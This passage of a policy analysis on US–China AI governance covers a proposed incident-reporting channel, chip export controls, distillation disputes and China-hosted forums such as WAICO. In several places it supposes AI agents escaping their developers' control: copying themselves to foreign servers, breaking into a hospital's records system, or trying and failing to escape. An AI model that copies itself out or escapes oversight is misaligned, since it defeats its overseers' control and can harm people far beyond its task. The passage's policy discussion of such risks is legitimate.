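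Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Under that rule, Beijing should call as soon as it learns of the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack on a hospital. Under his threshold, Beijing might wait until it knew that the records system had failed.

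A low threshold gives earlier warnings but could produce so many that officials stop paying attention, while a high threshold would miss some of the most important signs of danger from ASI. An agent that copied itself to a foreign server without permission and did nothing else might cause almost no harm, but both governments would have good reason to want to know about it. Neither threshold would clearly cover an agent that tried to escape and failed, because no foreign computer would be involved. Governments could add such cases to the list, but each would then be reporting failures inside its own laboratories to its main rival.

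The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 are a Cold War precedent. Their staff exchanged notifications about missile launches and other military activities. An AI centre would need people who understand both server logs and diplomatic messages. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the staff would need authority to contact them at any hour.

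The channel must also stay open when relations are bad. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News reports that the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it afterwards. An AI incident during a crisis over Taiwan would be the easiest to mistake for an attack, and a government that had closed the channel in protest could not use it to explain what had happened.

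In the hospital case, Beijing would have to tell the Americans enough to help them stop the agents. It could send the internet addresses the agents were using, the accounts they had taken over and the time they escaped. It would not need to send the model or explain how the company had trained it. If the agents had found an unknown software flaw, however, a useful warning would have to describe it, and Chinese intelligence might prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Washington would face a similar choice, since its reply could reveal how it traces attacks. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short form with fixed questions and a promise not to use the answers for hacking, though that promise would be hard to verify.

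Even a perfect message would not prove that the break-in was an accident. Sisson distinguishes unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but a government that had ordered an attack would have reason to call it an accident. American officials could compare the message with their own evidence and check whether the agents stopped when the company said it had shut them down. Regular exchanges before any emergency would also help, because officials would already know what an honest report from the other side looked like.

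### Objections to slowing down

Neither government has accepted a slowdown. The United States objects mainly because it wants to keep its lead. In the weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint. At APEC he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that required care. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. His argument supports staying ahead in cyber defence, but it does not show that racing to ASI would be safe, because a stronger model could help a country defend itself and still escape its developer's control.

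Beijing might see a pause as a way of keeping China in second place, because it would leave the United States with more of the best chips and the strongest models. The state-run Global Times has already presented Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, but he told Trump in September that the two countries should build on their strengths "rather than erecting mutual barriers", in the words of Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026).

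Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the current gap in AI makes agreement on limits difficult. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire argued that China might accept limits in return for access to American technology if the gap were much larger, and that neither country would lose its position by stopping if there were no gap. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows at present.

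Trump claimed before the summit that China agreed with him about leaving the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks were more cautious. But wanting human control does not commit China to slowing down, so the two positions are closer than their language suggests. Each government can also cite the other's public refusal to stop as a reason to continue, like the two states in the payoff example.

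### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders still met, but the timing gave China another reason to suspect that the United States talks about shared risks while trying to keep China behind.

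American officials also have complaints. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said in July that China had adopted measures that created new risks for American firms and were meant to deter lawful national security actions.

The November rules also make it harder to build a safeguard proposed in several schemes for controlling ASI. Countries would rent chips in supervised data centres abroad, where inspectors could see what the chips were computing. This would give China access to advanced chips without letting it keep them. The United States is ruling out this compromise by restricting remote access, partly because its officials cannot reliably tell who is using the chips or for what. Better verification, if China accepted it, could therefore ease this concern and make the safeguard easier to build.

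Export controls may also weaken American bargaining power over time. Bessent said the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own supply chain. He thinks the companies are probably many years behind. If they succeed, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for limits on ASI, and inspectors will no longer be able to count most of the world's advanced chips at factories in Taiwan.

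### Accusations of copying

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate another model's answers. A chatbot's user can collect millions of answers for this purpose without seeing the model's code or weights. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation is also a normal way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

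These accusations affect an ASI agreement in two ways. A developer that fears copying will be reluctant to give foreign testers the access they need, even though answering a few thousand test questions would reveal much less than answering millions. Copying also shortens any lead, so American companies could argue that a slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up by imitation. It is just as reasonable to conclude that racing to build a new model first gains less than its supporters expect if rivals can copy the model within months. A model trained only to imitate is also unlikely to go far beyond its source, so distillation alone would do more to close a gap than to produce ASI.

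MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda to protect the talks from these disputes. The two governments would exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without trying to negotiate an arms-control deal. This agenda is probably the best way to keep officials talking in 2027, and it would suit the incident channel. It could not produce a limit on ASI, because nearly every proposed limit depends on controlling chips, inspecting models, or both.

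## What China-hosted forums can and cannot contribute

The table compares the China-hosted forums with other forums where governments and experts discuss AI. It leaves out the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any limit on ASI.

| Venue | Legal form | Do the US and Chinese governments both take part? | Is loss of control on the agenda? | Can it bind or inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
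| Wuzhen Summit | Forum, run by a body without member states | China hosts; the United States has no formal role | Yes, in speeches and expert reports | No |
| World AI Conference (WAIC) | Forum | China hosts; the United States has no formal role | Yes, in speeches and expert meetings | No |
| WAICO | Intergovernmental organisation, apparently not yet operating | China only | Not among its announced tasks | No such powers announced |
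| UN scientific panel | Advisory body | Both have nationals on it, but Washington voted against its appointment | Yes | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Forum | Yes, the United States at working level | Only within the theme of safe AI | No |
| AI summits | Forums | Yes | Central in 2023, marginal by 2026 | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Network of government bodies | United States only | Yes, in some members' tests | No |
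| US–China dialogue | Talks between two governments | Yes | Yes, in the American plan for the talks | No |

VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), the source for the last row, reports that Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover preserving human control and evaluating advanced models before release. None of these venues could enforce a limit on ASI, but the Chinese ones could still matter because of who meets there and what those people later persuade their governments to accept.

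### Access to Chinese developers and scientists

The Shanghai conference is one of the best opportunities for foreign scientists to compare testing methods with Chinese colleagues, because China is outside the network of safety institutes. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 1,568 experts attended the 2026 conference, including 432 foreign speakers. These figures come from the host and don't show how many people came to discuss safety. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes the 2025 conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues because it brought so many experts together.

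*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains four analysts' descriptions of the 2026 conference, written for the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Triolo was impressed by Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory both trains and tests large models. Zhou presented a single process for checking a model's abilities, safety and use of tools throughout its development. Because the laboratory builds models, its staff know how to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, but it would also be judging its competitors if it tested other companies' models. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release.

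Several Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. A common standard would fall far short of an inspectorate, but inspectors would need one. Graylin also found that most Chinese frontier developers treat safety as a matter of following government rules, which they already consider burdensome. Some argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because developers short of computing power skimp on testing. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips, which they could use to train stronger models.

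Chinese experts also take part in forums outside China. Two sit on the UN panel, and Z.ai made the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Meetings in Shanghai bring together many more Chinese experts, including engineers and local officials who may never attend a meeting in Geneva.

### Countries left out elsewhere

Zeng, who co-led the Wuzhen report, argues in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (2026) that most intergovernmental AI organisations have overlooked developing countries and given the UN too little support. Most African countries never joined the early initiatives, which supports the first complaint. Participants in the Brookings discussion replied that WAICO also has few African participants and is mostly for show. They were wrong about Africa, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle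 East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The charge that WAICO is mostly for show is harder to dismiss. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or about eight a year for each country if 130 countries shared them equally. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, quotes Veronika Blablová, who thinks WAICO mostly relabels work that China already does with individual countries.

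Some governments want WAICO to do more. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an international network of AI schools and research centres under it, according to Global Times (2026). *What is WAICO?*, in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, describes the organisation as offering developing economies an alternative to American chips, cloud services and closed models.

China's open models may already have done more for poorer countries than its diplomacy. An article by the state broadcaster China Media Group describes Sunflower, an assistant that runs on Alibaba's Qwen model and advises Ugandan farmers in more than 30 local languages. Uganda did not need to sign the WAICO agreement to use Qwen, and it is not among the 37 countries known to have signed.

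For ASI, the strongest reason to include developing countries is that some of them host advanced chips. Triolo mentions an allegation that the Chinese developer Moonshot has used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Seven Southeast Asian states have signed the WAICO agreement, and a chip register or inspection scheme would need the consent of any that host data centres with such chips. WAICO could be a place to seek that consent, although neither China nor the other signatories have announced plans to use it that way.

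### Experts who agree before officials can

Scientists at the Track 2 meetings in Beijing and Shanghai called for verifiable red lines well before any government was ready to negotiate them. Some of their concerns have since reached China's leaders. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati writes that Xi's July 2026 speech contains his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Kendra Schaefer adds that he called for new AI laws, technical monitoring of risks, and emergency response. Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

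The experts may have influenced Xi, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to DigiChina, thinks Beijing became more interested in safety once Chinese models approached the frontier, because a country that wants to lead on AI has to address other countries' concerns. Arcesati doubts that Xi meant the same thing by human control as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before his speech, defined the term broadly enough to include preserving human judgment and power.

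Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference and came away with different impressions. Graylin reports that Chinese regulators still use "safety" mainly to mean control of information, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far with them. He would start with the risk that terrorists and criminals use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons. Triolo thinks that official attitudes are beginning to change, and that China now has a serious community of safety researchers. Both could be right, since researchers can take up a subject years before regulators do.

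Experts could make progress on definitions in the meantime. At a Shanghai session on cooperation over AGI, participants discussed letting each country keep its own laws while agreeing on how the systems connect. Under this approach, states would share a list of incident types, a reporting form, thresholds for urgency and a set of tests whose results they all accept. Participants had the Incidents at Sea Agreement in mind as a precedent. This work could supply the definition of an incident that the US–China channel still lacks.

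The idea of red lines has also spread beyond the Track 2 meetings. An article on the World Internet Conference website reports that Zhang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called for a ban on unrestricted self-replication by AI systems. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had proposed a similar red line.

### The host's control of the agenda

China's internet regulator has an unusually direct role at Wuzhen. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, also chairs the World Internet Conference, according to Zawya's *The 2026 World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit Concludes Successfully* (2026). His agency is responsible for censoring China's internet, and the conference invites foreigners to discuss how to govern the internet. Five central government ministries and commissions organise the Shanghai conference with the city. Samm Sacks, who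 attended in 2026, writes in DigiChina that officials and academics used careful language on the main stage, while smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, worries more about what happens after a forum than about what people say on stage. He argues in CEIAS that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, until their methods become normal practice. On this view, WAICO could spread a model of AI governance that gives little weight to human rights without replacing any existing body. Graylin acknowledges a related danger, that other governments might lend legitimacy to China's rules on political content by adopting joint safety standards with it.

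China's control of the venue seems to restrict discussion of ASI less than discussion of censorship or Taiwan. The statement that scientists issued in Shanghai in 2025 went well beyond Chinese policy, and Zhou signed it. Accusing a Chinese laboratory of hiding a serious accident would be a harder test of what speakers can say.

Taiwan poses a practical problem for China-hosted forums, as well as a question of free speech. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina that Taiwan is building a language model from its own data to depend less on Chinese ones. She doubts that Beijing would support this, despite Xi's call to respect cultural diversity. Beijing is also unlikely to accept Taiwan as an equal participant in a Chinese organisation, even for talks about chips.

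### Development before safety

Neither WAICO's announced tasks nor the main text from the 2026 Wuzhen summit would limit dangerous models. Both are far more about access and development. But governments at the UN Global Dialogue also ranked capacity-building above safety, so China is offering what many of them have asked for. An organisation focused only on extreme risk would probably attract fewer governments.

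A focus on development and sovereignty can still displace work on safety. If WAICO's staff spend their first years arranging courses and connecting hospital software, governments may feel that they have dealt with AI governance when they have not addressed the problem of control. The emphasis on sovereignty also gives any member a ready reason to refuse an inspection.

Blablová thinks WAICO could make widely used models safer if it encouraged stricter testing. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones. Safer models would reduce misuse, and the effort could give governments experience with testing before they have to deal with more dangerous systems.

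### American and European forums

The United States leads its own arrangement on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, called Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. According to Brookings, it had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also endorsed a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

Pax Silica does no better than WAICO on most of the same tests. Washington sets the agenda, China is absent, and the declared priorities are supply and growth. Several participants in the Brookings discussion wondered what the initiative offers without a public plan. But it includes the Netherlands, home to ASML, which gives it influence over the chip supply that WAICO lacks. That influence could help control ASI if its members ever wanted to track chips for safety reasons.

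Members of an American-led group also depend on decisions made in Washington. Financial Express reports that the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on 12 June. Many Pax Silica signatories later wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models. Blablová thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner. That impression may not last. Graylin cites July press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its own best models.

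France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to meet G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. Brookings lists no Chinese company among the guests. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries. The leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online, and their talks on AI otherwise centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

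The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has gone further in law than any of these groups. In 2024 it opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which binds the countries that ratify it. Neither China nor any African state helped negotiate it. The treaty excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, so it would do little to constrain a state-run ASI project.

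Britain's 2023 summit did best on two of the tests because it focused on loss of control over AI and included both the United States and China. But both choices depended on the host, and France and India later chose other priorities. The host therefore controls each of these forums. The main difference in China is that the host also restricts public criticism of itself, and foreign governments should consider this when they rely on a Chinese forum for information about Chinese laboratories.

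### Forum shopping and the UN

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give a favourable result. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright. Developing countries were resisting this at the World Intellectual Property Organization, so the rich countries moved the issue into world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The agreement that followed allowed trade sanctions against countries that broke it.

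Negotiating outside an established forum can also help get around a deadlock. Campaigners and middle powers took negotiations on banning anti-personnel landmines outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block progress, and had the 1997 treaty within about a year. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but other countries still cleared their minefields. An ASI treaty without the United States and China, however, would leave most of the danger in place.

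Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, and critics see it as a rival to the UN. Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that the UN's leadership did not see WAICO as a rival, or at least wanted to maintain close ties with China. Gong Ke, a Chinese AI policy expert interviewed in Lin and Chen (2026), *From digital to embodied intelligence*, denies that China seeks to compete with any country.

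Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, while those who see WAICO as complementary are right about its programme. Guterres has proposed a UN fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing power, and WAICO's work is similar enough that the two could cooperate. Two organisations can both train officials with some duplicated effort, but they could undermine each other if both certified models. If WAICO issued safety certificates with lax standards, a country that failed an audit under the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues could ask its trading partners to accept a WAICO certificate instead.

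States also join rival groups at the same time. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and its government has a seat on an AI commission launched by the UN's telecommunications agency. A country in this position can play the sponsors off against each other. It can also carry ideas between them, which may become useful if Washington and Beijing stop talking.

### One central institution or many

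Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine this choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* A central body could have more political influence, save countries the expense of following many separate processes, and make forum shopping harder. Small states would benefit particularly, because they cannot afford to send experts to every meeting.

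However, large institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. They also face a trade-off, because strict rules drive some states away and weak rules achieve little. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because states would be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended monitoring whether the separate bodies were learning to work together.

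Later work has moved towards coordinating existing bodies. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) that rivalry between major powers makes an ambitious new institution unrealistic, so states should strengthen existing institutions and the links between them. One participant in the Brookings discussion similarly compared the UN's best role to conducting an orchestra.

The right degree of centralisation depends on the task. Many organisations can teach officials, study AI risks or develop tests, and some competition might improve the work. A limit on training needs more centralisation, because a developer could otherwise move to whichever country had the loosest rule. States that wanted such a limit would need a single threshold, one chip register or several that share data, and an agreed way to settle accusations. At first, an agreement between the United States,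 China and the main chip suppliers could set the rule without a universal organisation, while WAICO, the UN and others helped their members apply it.

### Effects on conduct

Evidence that texts from China-hosted forums have changed anyone's conduct is weak. On the eve of the 2026 Wuzhen summit, DeepSeek announced that it would publish more of the software it uses to run large models, according to China Media Group. This matched the summit's open-source theme, but DeepSeek had already been publishing models and software for years. Even if the summit prompted the announcement, greater openness does nothing to restrain dangerous models.

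The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory offers a better example for safety. In the summer of 2025 it tested a range of models against the risk framework it had published with Concordia AI. However, the laboratory had helped write that framework, so the tests do not show that a forum persuaded it. The official action plan from that year's Shanghai conference had detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI found it unclear how China would carry them out. China's ratification of the WAICO agreement is a definite legal step, but it places no known duty on Chinese developers.

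There is better evidence that the Seoul summit influenced developers. In the weeks before the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and Meta linked its framework to the Seoul commitments. The effect was modest, since the companies set their own thresholds, but it suggests that a forum is more likely to change conduct when it obtains a specific promise from named developers and sets a deadline.

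### Taking part without joining

Foreign governments can engage with WAICO without joining it. Graylin suggests they could seek observer status, help write its evaluation standards, and connect its programmes to the proposed UN fund. He accepts the sceptics' view that Beijing gives up little by making its offers and that they serve its interests, but thinks they are worth testing if they make Chinese AI easier to check. If Western governments stay away, they will have no say in how WAICO trains officials or sets standards.

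Caster's objection applies most strongly to full membership. He treats Serbia's signature as a warning to Europe, because a European founder makes the organisation look less like a Chinese project. An observer also lends it some legitimacy, but less than a member does. Participation could also replace harder talks, particularly if ministers attend ceremonies but engineers never compare tests.

The case for scientists attending is stronger because they can exchange methods without endorsing Chinese policy. They would need to protect sensitive information, including details of flaws that could help someone attack a model. Their governments could make such meetings more useful by asking for something specific, such as a draft incident report form that Chinese and American officials could test in the bilateral dialogue.

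Schaefer, writing in DigiChina, considers WAICO more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations, which she says have not been particularly successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining support. Graylin is watching for WAICO's first substantial work programme and for any OECD member asking to become an observer.
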